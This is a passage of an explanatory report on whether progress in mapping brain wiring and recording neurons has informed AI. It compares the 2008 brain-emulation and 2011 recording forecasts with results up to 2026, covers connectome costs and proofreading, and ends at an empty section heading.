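# Has progress in measuring brains informed AI capability or alignment?

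## What is being measured, and what would count as informing AI

Neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) have exchanged ideas since the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a logic gate. Most AI systems today are artificial neural networks, which are large sets of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The units only loosely resemble brain cells. Since about 2008, neuroscientists have become far better at measuring real brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain and recordings from about a million cells at once in living mice. Many neuroscientists, and some funders, expected such measurements to yield more capable AI. Others hoped for progress on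 alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. They reasoned that a machine built more like a human brain might be easier to align with human values.

### Neurons, synapses and change

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other cells. When its input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down a long fibre to junctions called synapses, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, that makes the next neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a fruit fly's has about 140,000. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300.

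Synapses change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that some synapses strengthen or weaken within seconds, some need minutes of sustained activity, and others change only after hours, once the cell has made new proteins. Adult brains also grow new connections and drop old ones, and *Rewiring the connectome*, a review of that evidence, links this rewiring to learning. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, alter how whole populations of neurons respond and whether their synapses change at all. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in a longer workshop report also titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*, count only two timescales in a large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Its weights are set during a long pretraining period and stay fixed while the model is in use.

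### Wiring from dead tissue, activity from living animals

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and through how many synapses. Connectomics, the work of producing one, requires a dead brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron or merged two. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. It also preserves labels on particular molecules, which electron microscopy reveals little about. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and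 Jain, 2026) presents a recent connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord.

The result is something like a circuit diagram with most of the component values missing. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review centred on the fly, describes the gaps. The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, because the effect also depends on the receptors present, how reliably the synapse releases its transmitter, and how the receiving cell combines its inputs. Anatomy does not directly reveal whether a connection excites or inhibits. Software can predict the transmitter from the synapse's appearance, with some errors, but in flies the transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Maps of chemical synapses also omit gap junctions, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. Signals that travel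 outside the wiring are missing too. *Bridging complexity through integrative systems neuroscience* cites work on roundworms in which a dense network of such signals, carried by molecules called neuropeptides, had important effects on how circuits functioned.

A connectome's main limitation is that it records one animal at one moment. The same wiring can support different computations depending on neuromodulators, recent activity and what the animal is doing. Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that the connectome has been "necessary but rarely sufficient" for explaining a circuit. Still, in the fly's visual system, researchers used connections alone to sort a class of neurons into three subtypes and to predict a circuit for seeing shapes. Recordings in living flies later confirmed the prediction.

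Recording activity requires a living animal. Electrophysiology uses electrodes to pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons. It detects individual spikes with millisecond precision, but it samples only hundreds to a few thousand cells along the electrode's path, and inserting electrodes damages the brain. Schons compares the method to dangling microphones over a conference room, where it can be hard to work out who said what. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This covers many more cells, but often at one to thirty frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Brain scanners such as functional MRI work on people without surgery and cover the whole brain, but they blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons.

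These recordings also have limits. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously at single-neuron, single-spike resolution. Sessions last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. And a recording of two neurons firing together does not show whether one drives the other. To find out, experimenters have to intervene, for instance with optogenetics, which lets them switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

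Wiring and activity data from the same animal would complement each other well, because activity can determine the connection strengths that anatomy leaves unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare. Anyone building a working model from a connectome therefore has to guess or fit many of these strengths.

### Simulation and emulation

Two models can behave alike for different reasons, and much of the argument about brains and AI depends on whether those reasons matter. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs but not necessarily their internal causes, while an emulation produces those outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

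Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so it contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

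The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the field, who also gave it a formal version. Take a system with an internal state *x*, a rule *f* that moves the state forward one step given inputs *I*, and a function *g* that turns the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out models that produce the right outputs only through a cleverly chosen *G*.

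A strict reading of this definition would probably exclude every brain model. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences between them and a copy grow over time. An otherwise perfect copy of a brain that started in a slightly different state would therefore drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise and the model behaves in a way the original might well have.

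What counts as an emulation depends on the "chosen level of detail". One emulation might stop at spikes and synapses while another goes down to single molecules, and nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. According to Schons, a viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. No existing model has all four. The word "simulation" is used more loosely than the definitions suggest. Schons denies in that essay that language models are brain simulators, yet calls them successful brain simulations in a companion text, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Under the definition above they are at most simulations, because they match some of what people write but are not claimed to match how brains produce it.

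### Three grades of influence

Advocates and sceptics of brain-inspired AI often draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Zador and colleagues (2026) trace all the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Zador's own statements can also be hard to reconcile. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he called transformers, the design behind modern language models, "almost a counter-example" to the field's successes, but the 2026 paper counts their attention mechanism among the successes.

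"Informed by neuroscience" can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, AI researchers borrow a general idea about brains, such as that many simple connected units can add up to intelligence. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a published conversation among researchers, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says AI mostly gets "directional inspirations" from neuroscience, meaning hints about what to try, while researchers have to work out how using mathematics and engineering.

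The influence is stronger when a specific experimental finding about particular cells or circuits becomes a feature of an AI design. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for computer vision, are the usual candidate. Hassabis et al. (2017) proposed this sort of transfer in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, writing that any newly discovered biological computation critical to a cognitive function should be a candidate for building into machines.

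Brain measurements influence AI most directly when a large dataset goes into the system itself. A connectome might determine which units connect, or recordings might serve as training targets. Brain-derived AI is AI whose structure, parameters or training signal comes from measurements of brains, not only from a general idea about them. Its builders don't need to understand why the data look as they do. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about emulation, which they said requires a database of low-level facts and the local rules by which brain states change, but no theory of what each part is for.

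The grades help show how much the new instruments have contributed. A general idea needs hardly any measurement, and a design based on a 1959 experiment is evidence for the value of neuroscience but not of million-neuron recordings. The familiar quip that "engineers don't study birds to build better planes" has the same ambiguity. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* replies that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that AI, unlike aeronautics, aims to match the animal. Both points are fair, but the pioneers took ideas and findings from birds and did not build aircraft from scans of them.

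### Three questions for any claimed influence

Dates and what the inventors were reading at the time help establish whether an idea came first from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues include in their list the discovery that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the same passage, they acknowledge that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had "independently formalized the same signal" for machine learning. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes the link to dopamine as a convergence that came later. Such convergence suggests that the engineers' idea was a good one, but it does not make neuroscience the source.

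One test of whether brain measurement has informed AI is whether the borrowed element improved the system in a controlled comparison. Fly-brain videos from September 2026 show why this comparison is needed. People posted clips of the newly released male fly connectome playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and steering a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model's author said that it was overtrained on one track, did not generalise to others and made little use of visual input. A fair test would hold the network's size, training data and computing budget fixed and replace the brain-derived part with a scrambled or standard version.

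The hardest of the three questions is whether AI researchers would have found the idea anyway, since nobody can rerun history. The best evidence that they would have is that someone in AI invented it independently. If engineers had tried and failed to solve the problem for a long time until a laboratory result led to a solution, that would be evidence that they wouldn't have.

An invented example shows how the grades and the questions work together. Engineers want a small drone to fly back to its launch point without satellite navigation. Knowing that bees find their way home, they decide that a navigator needs a running memory of its journey and add one to the drone's network. At this stage they are using only a general idea. Then a laboratory reports that certain neurons in the bee hold the direction of travel for twenty seconds after landing and then reset. The engineers use this specific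 finding by giving the drone's memory the same reset. Finally, someone publishes the connectome of the bee's navigation centre, and the engineers use this dataset directly by copying its 4,000 neurons and all their connections into the network.

Suppose the drone with the bee's wiring gets home on 90 flights out of 100. To tell whether the wiring helped, we need to compare it with other networks. If the same network with its connections shuffled gets home on 89, the particular wiring added almost nothing, and the success came from training. If the shuffled network gets home on only 55, and a standard network with the same size and training on 60, the bee data helped. Even then, the copied circuit might only keep a running sum of speed and heading, a method sailors have long used. In that case, the connectome would have improved this drone without giving engineers a new method.

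### Paths from brain data to AI

Brain data could inform AI in several ways. Engineers can copy a principle of brain organisation into a network's architecture. They can turn recordings into a training signal, for example through neural regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) to make a network's internal representations more like those recorded in a brain. They can build models directly from brain wiring and recordings, including digital twins (networks trained to predict how one animal's recorded neurons respond to new stimuli) and perhaps one day full emulations. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of an AI model represent and do, can borrow neuroscientists' methods. Research on reward circuits might also clarify what people value, and so what an AI system should aim for. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*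 (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight such proposals, from fine-tuning AI systems on brain data to inferring the brain's own loss functions. It describes many of them as embryonic, often found only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations.

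## Mapping the wiring of brains: forecasts and results

The first connectome took more than ten years and covered about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published it in 1986, after following every cell of the roundworm *C. elegans* by hand through electron microscope images. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. Some of this increase in scale came from machines that slice and photograph tissue. Much of the rest came from tracing software, which uses the same kind of neural network that engineers use to recognise everyday images. The clearest benefit in connectomics so far has gone from AI to neuroscience.

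### Preparing, slicing and imaging the tissue

Researchers begin by pumping fixative through the animal's brain as it dies, which preserves the tissue's structure. They remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal that makes cell membranes visible under an electron microscope. Then they embed it in plastic so that a knife can cut it cleanly. These steps work reliably for samples about a millimetre thick, but are harder for a whole mouse brain. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary by leading connectomics researchers, listed unsolved problems that included staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and cutting it without losing any.

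The slices have to be very thin because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres across. Connectomics teams usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two ways of working. Some teams cut first and collect the sections on flexible tape to image later. Others image the top of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and image again. The second method avoids handling fragile sections but destroys each layer, so no layer can be imaged again. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom reported that technicians still scooped floating sections out of a water bath with an eyelash, and that a new prototype at Harvard could collect them on tape automatically.

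Imaging large volumes of brain tissue takes years. The fastest electron microscopes now split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such a machine can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but averages only 100 to 200 million when downtime and sample changes are included. They calculate that twenty of these machines, running day and night, would need about four years to image one mouse brain. An advanced instrument can cost $10 million, plus about the same amount for upkeep over three to five years, and only a handful of institutions own several.

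The images of one mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Those of a human brain would fill more than 2,000 exabytes, compared with around 16,000 exabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression can shrink the files by a factor of up to 128, so storage is a large expense but probably won't prevent brain mapping.

### Tracing and proofreading

Even small misalignments between neighbouring images cause the tracing software to make mistakes, and tiny error rates in the tracing itself add up. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 sections of 20 nanometres each, so a program that follows it correctly from one section to the next 99.99 per cent of the time would still go wrong about five times.

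People used to do all of this tracing by hand. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre for tracing cell membranes. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing a sample of that size would have taken at least 500,000 people a year. Zanichelli and colleagues give an average of around 11 hours per neuron for early dense reconstructions.

Neural networks then took over most of the tracing. They learn what membranes and synapses look like from images that people have labelled. One successful design, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards, deciding at each step which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. Proofreaders still have to correct the software's mistakes, but they have far less to do. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous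 system* (2026) puts the human labour behind the map at 44 years. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about half an hour per neuron, or a twentieth of the time manual tracing took. The comparison is rough because image quality and standards of completeness differ between projects.

Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's. Proofreading just the local part of the axon of one mouse pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type in the cortex, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing alternatives to the standard pipeline, estimated that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of a project's total cost.

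*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. That is just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell. Pyramidal cells are among the most difficult neurons to trace, which probably explains much of the gap. But the two figures also show how uncertain it still is how much proofreading a mouse brain would need.

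AI may now be reducing the work of proofreading too. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, a system that generates many possible ways of joining the fragments of a neuron. A second network, with a wider field of view, then evaluates which result has a plausible shape. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The same gain would cut Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years to about 1,200. In late 2025 it was still unclear whether the gain would carry over to other tissue and microscopes.

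### The forecasts of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom based their scanning requirements on a workshop where most participants agreed that emulation would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At that resolution, a human brain has about 10²¹ voxels. The requirement has held up well. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 10-nanometre cubes, which gives 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

The forecast of imaging speed was bolder. The tape-based method of the time recorded about a million voxels a second, so even ten cubic millimetres of tissue would have taken around 200 years. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a microscope with 1,000 beams, each working at that speed, was achievable "within the next ten years". A thousand of these microscopes could image a human brain in under four years if only a tenth of it needed the full resolution. Slicing the brain would take another thousand machines three and a half years.

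Nobody has built a connectomics microscope with close to 1,000 beams, or assembled a thousand machines. Engineers made each beam faster instead of adding that many. By 2015 a 61-beam machine was approaching a billion voxels a second in bursts, the total speed the roadmap had expected by 2018, so the forecast of peak speed was about right. Average speed, which matters more for a project that lasts years, is still a fifth to a tenth of that billion.

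The roadmap was much too optimistic about how soon the maps would follow. It suggested that existing methods could yield a detailed connectome "in the very near future", in particular the exact connections of cortical minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of cells. This was wrong by decades if it meant a whole human brain, and by more than ten years if it meant small pieces of cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected that computing power and the funding of large scanning and processing facilities would be the most likely limits on large-scale simulation. They knew that tracing by hand was far too slow and called for automation, but for mammals the largest cost has turned out to be having people check the automated tracing.

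Doug Clow thought scanning was the weakest part of the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap. In a reply posted as *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* (2010), he wrote that "you just can't scan enough of a brain" with microscopes of the required resolution. He has been right so far about human brains, but his claim that it can't be done now looks too strong, since twenty existing machines could, in theory, image a whole mouse brain in four years.

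### What researchers have mapped

Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast for small animals was more accurate. They wrote that detailed anatomy of a small brain "appears entirely feasible", and it was, although the adult fly took another 16 years. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, took 21 million images of an adult female fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). FlyWire, the project that turned the images into a connectome, started proofreading in 2019 and published the result in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

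The male map of September 2026 covers the nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord) as well as the brain and optic lobes. All three come from one animal and have been proofread, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*. Because the neck was intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. The consortium sorted the neurons into 11,710 types and compared them with those of the female. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain exist only in males or differ in form between the sexes, but 12 per cent show differences in wiring, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology. Finding this required a map of the whole brain, because the differences cluster in regions involved in decision-making and rerouting sensory information, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. Modellers also use fly connectomes as the wiring for simulations.

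Repeat maps have also become faster to make. Researchers completed eight more worm connectomes in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speed-up over the original. Researchers need connectomes from more than one animal to tell which parts of the wiring are fixed by genes and which reflect an individual's experience.

The larval zebrafish brain will probably be the next one mapped completely, and the first from a vertebrate. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains at synaptic resolution. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that software had finished tracing the neurons and that people were still proofreading the traces.

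Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains, so no one can yet copy the design of a complete one, from its senses to its muscles. MICrONS, a US research programme that also had aims in machine learning, mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The sample contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by 2025 proofreaders had fully corrected only about 1,700 of the neurons. A human sample of the same size, from the temporal cortex, is less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had finished 104. Many axons extend beyond the edges of samples this small, so the maps show connections between neighbouring cells well but long-distance connections hardly at all.

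### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron after adjusting for inflation, or about $5 million in total. They estimate roughly $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects, which is a 165-fold fall in about four decades, or a little under fourfold per decade.

The $100 covers the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, but for the small neurons of a young fish. Proofreading alone costs $400 for the local axon of a single mouse pyramidal cell. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an expert estimate that better images and software might bring that down to about $80.

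A short companion to their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in five years, when the historical rate would only halve the price. It could happen if something like PATHFINDER removes most of the human labour, but it requires a sharp break from the trend. Multiplying by the number of neurons shows how much depends on this:

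| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Whole human brain (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses cost thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. To meet them, the cost of mapping a neuron would have to fall from today's zebrafish price by a factor of 7 for the mouse, to about $14, and by a factor of 86 for the human, to about $1.16. These budgets cover only the map, which is one part of what a human emulation would cost.

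Even perfect tracing software would not bring the cost of mapping a mouse neuron down to $1 with current microscopes. Twenty microscopes at $10 million each, plus the same amount for upkeep, would cost $400 million, or nearly $6 per mouse neuron before any tracing. Imaging costs also rise with the volume of tissue, so a neuron with long, widely spread branches costs more to image than a compact one. Reaching $1 would require both cheaper imaging and nearly automatic proofreading.

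### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper because it works with ordinary light microscopes. The method swells tissue, usually to 4 to 16 times its original width. Some versions now reach 24-fold or more, enough to make out details of about 15 nanometres. In 2025 a team using a method called LICONN traced densely packed neurons in the mouse cortex and hippocampus with a standard light microscope and tracing software borrowed from electron microscopy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscope pipelines.

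LICONN's molecular labels also distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and reveal some gap junctions. For building a working model, this information may matter more than the price.

The method is still slow. The LICONN team needed six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one 91-beam electron microscope. But light microscopes are far cheaper, so a laboratory could run many of them. The team also did not use the fastest optics available.

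Barcoding is meant to reduce the cost of proofreading by making each neuron produce its own random combination of marker proteins. If the software loses track of an axon at a damaged section, it can identify the same cell further on by its barcode. An early version from 2007, Brainbow, gave neurons about 100 distinguishable colours. Using 25 proteins, each either present or absent, would give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million.

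That is far fewer than the number of neurons in a human brain, so many cells would share a barcode. Mix-ups are most likely when two cells with the same barcode also connect to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this would affect about 10 million human neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, and the cells' positions would help to resolve many of these cases.

Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. Researchers deliver the genes with viruses, and one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. E11 Bio is developing a method that combines barcodes with expansion microscopy to map whole mammalian brains. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it in 2025, nobody had shown that it worked at anything like that scale.

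### Plans for a whole mouse brain

The case for mapping a mouse next is that it is a mammal with a cortex organised broadly like a human's, and its brain is small enough that mapping it in a single project is conceivable. But E11 Bio puts the mouse brain at about 6,500 times the size of the fly's, and notes projections that one mouse connectome would cost more than the Human Genome Project.

*The Mind of a Mouse* called in 2020 for academic, philanthropic and corporate partners to map a whole mouse brain, using enough machines in parallel to finish in years rather than decades. In 2023 Wellcome recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years (2033 to 2038). Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a Wellcome estimate of about 15 years and $10 billion. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that many of the MICrONS researchers had joined an effort to map an entire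 mouse brain. This would have taken decades or centuries with the methods of the time, so they would need new techniques to finish within a decade.

None of these target dates has arrived, so it is too soon to judge the forecasts. The 2023 labour estimate may be too high if PATHFINDER's gains hold up on a whole brain. Imaging could be harder to speed up. It would take about four years on twenty of the best current electron microscopes, so finishing a map by 2033 would probably require imaging to start before the end of this decade.

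In 2026 researchers were still working out how to do the project. Early that year, Jain and Lichtman wrote that many laboratories were trying to devise an approach, and called the task "daunting". When the male fly map came out in September, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology described it as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. The most ambitious mouse efforts that Zanichelli and colleagues list as under way cover samples of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

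Some funders have committed money to the longer goal. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, the summary of a grant awarded in 2024, describes a plan to obtain the structure of complete vertebrate and mammalian brains. It lists "Could we make better AI by learning from brains?" among the questions the project hopes to help answer. By contrast, Bock, whose images made the FlyWire connectome possible, plans to spend the next part of his career on smaller, comparative projects rather than another "Mount Everest" connectome. He told The Transmitter in October 2026 about a $19 million effort to open up the technology to other biologists.

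## Recording living neurons: forecasts and results

Researchers can image a preserved brain over years, but they have to record a living brain at the speed it works. That makes recording harder to scale than connectomics. Even so, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown faster than the best-known forecast, made in 2011, predicted. Electrodes record somewhat more neurons than forecast. Calcium imaging records about a thousand times as many as forecast, but it misses many individual spikes.

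### Electrodes

A spike changes the voltage in the fluid around a neuron, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. For decades, most experimenters recorded one neuron at a time with a fine metal electrode. Neuropixels probes, introduced in 2017, put about 960 recording sites and their amplifiers on a silicon needle 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick. A standard probe reads 384 of its sites at once.

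Each site picks up several neurons, and each neuron shows up at several sites. Software therefore has to work out which spike came from which cell, a step called spike sorting. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review by theorists, gives the usual model of the voltage *v* at electrode *n*:

*v*ₙ(*t*) = Σₐ Σₛ *T*ₙₐ(*t* − *s*) + *η*ₙ(*t*)

Here *T*ₙₐ is a template, the characteristic voltage shape that neuron *a* produces at electrode *n*. The sums run over all neurons and all times *s* at which each one fired, and *η* is noise. The software picks out large voltage events, groups them by shape, uses the average of each group as a template to search for more spikes, and repeats. A neuron can't fire twice within about a millisecond, so if one appears to, the software has probably counted two cells as one.

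The sorting problem has no unique solution. In 2021, sorting still needed a lot of correction by hand, according to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021). Any count of neurons recorded with electrodes therefore depends partly on how strict the researchers were in sorting.

Electrodes time spikes precisely and can reach deep into the brain. Newer ones made of flexible polymer can also follow the same neurons for weeks or months.

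### Calcium and voltage imaging

When a neuron fires, the calcium level inside it rises, and calcium imaging uses a protein that makes the neuron glow in response. The glow changes more slowly than the voltage, so the microscope records a smoothed version of the spikes. Recording more neurons also usually means imaging each one less often. The MICrONS team filmed about 75,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex at 6 to 10 frames a second. Light beads microscopy, which focuses laser pulses at many depths in quick succession, has captured about a million neurons across the top of the mouse cortex, but at only two frames a second. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an average firing rate of about four spikes a second for rodent cortex, so a typical neuron would fire about twice between frames.

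Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells in a mouse brain only down to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Larval zebrafish avoid this problem because they are transparent and have tiny brains. In 2013, researchers filmed about 80,000 of a larva's roughly 100,000 neurons at one frame a second.

Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes. Their signals tend to be weaker than those of calcium sensors, and the microscope has to take hundreds of frames a second. One team has imaged 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, though it presented data from only one fish. In the mouse cortex, researchers have recorded a little over 300 spiking neurons at 400 frames a second for more than 20 minutes.

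### The forecast of 2011

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated how fast recordings were growing. They collected 56 studies from about five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons recorded simultaneously in each period, as Musacchio (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. If *N*₀ is the number in a starting year *t*₀, the trend is:

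*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/7.4)

If the number of neurons recorded doubles every 7.4 years, it grows by a factor of 2^(15/7.4), or about 4.1, over the 15 years from 2011 to 2026. Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons by 2026, which implies roughly 250 in 2011.

Good electrode experiments in 2026 come very close to that number. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) introduced a probe that reads 1,536 sites at once, four times as many as a standard one. With two of these probes in each mouse, they recorded an average of 1,139 neurons a session. When they discarded channels to imitate standard equipment, the average fell to 285, so the number of neurons rose in proportion to the number of channels.

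But Stevenson and Kording plotted the largest recordings, not typical ones, and the largest electrode recordings now reach several thousand neurons. By that standard, their forecast was several times too low. Other assessments differ. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* describes the pace after 2011 as essentially unchanged, while Urai and colleagues wrote that growth had exceeded the prediction.

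Part of the disagreement is statistical. xcorr's neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) refitted the electrode data with a model that gives more weight to large recordings and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. When the model also allowed growth to speed up, the current doubling time was 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Electrode recordings grew from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand by 2025. If that was a tenfold rise, the number doubled about every five years, which fits Stevenson's revised range better than the original 7.4 years.

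The number of neurons recorded by imaging grew much faster for a while. In 2021, xcorr estimated a doubling time of just under two years, and a team reported recording a million mouse neurons. At that rate, the record would have passed four million by 2025, but in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still put it at about a million. The number may be levelling off, at least in mice, where microscopes have already covered much of the cortex they can easily reach.

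### Counting cells or counting spikes

It is hard to compare a recording of a million neurons filmed twice a second with one of a thousand neurons timed to the millisecond. To do so, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of useful readings per second, counting at most 200 readings. The table gives this measure for the recordings above, using the frame rate as the number of readings for imaging.

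| Recording | Neurons at once | Readings per second (maximum 200) | Neurons × readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1,536-channel probes, mouse | 1,139 | 200 | 230,000 |
| Calcium imaging, mouse visual cortex | 75,000 | 6–10 | 450,000–750,000 |
| Calcium imaging, top of mouse cortex | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Calcium imaging, larval zebrafish | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| Voltage imaging, mouse cortex | 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
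| Voltage imaging, larval zebrafish | 25,000–33,000 | 200 | 5,000,000–6,600,000 |

The million-neuron recording covers almost 900 times as many cells as the electrode session but yields only about nine times as much data per second. Even that gap depends on our cap on electrode readings. If we credited electrodes with 1,000 readings a second, which their precision would justify, the difference would be less than twofold.

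On this measure, the best recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. So the 2011 forecast looks too cautious whether we count cells or data. Progress looks much slower if we count only mammalian neurons whose individual spikes are visible, since that number has risen from a few hundred to several thousand.

Which count matters for AI depends on how researchers want to use the data. Slow recordings of many cells have been good enough to fit digital twins, which mostly predict how strongly neurons respond. Discovering a learning rule that depends on the exact order of spikes would also require data on their timing.

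### What more neurons add

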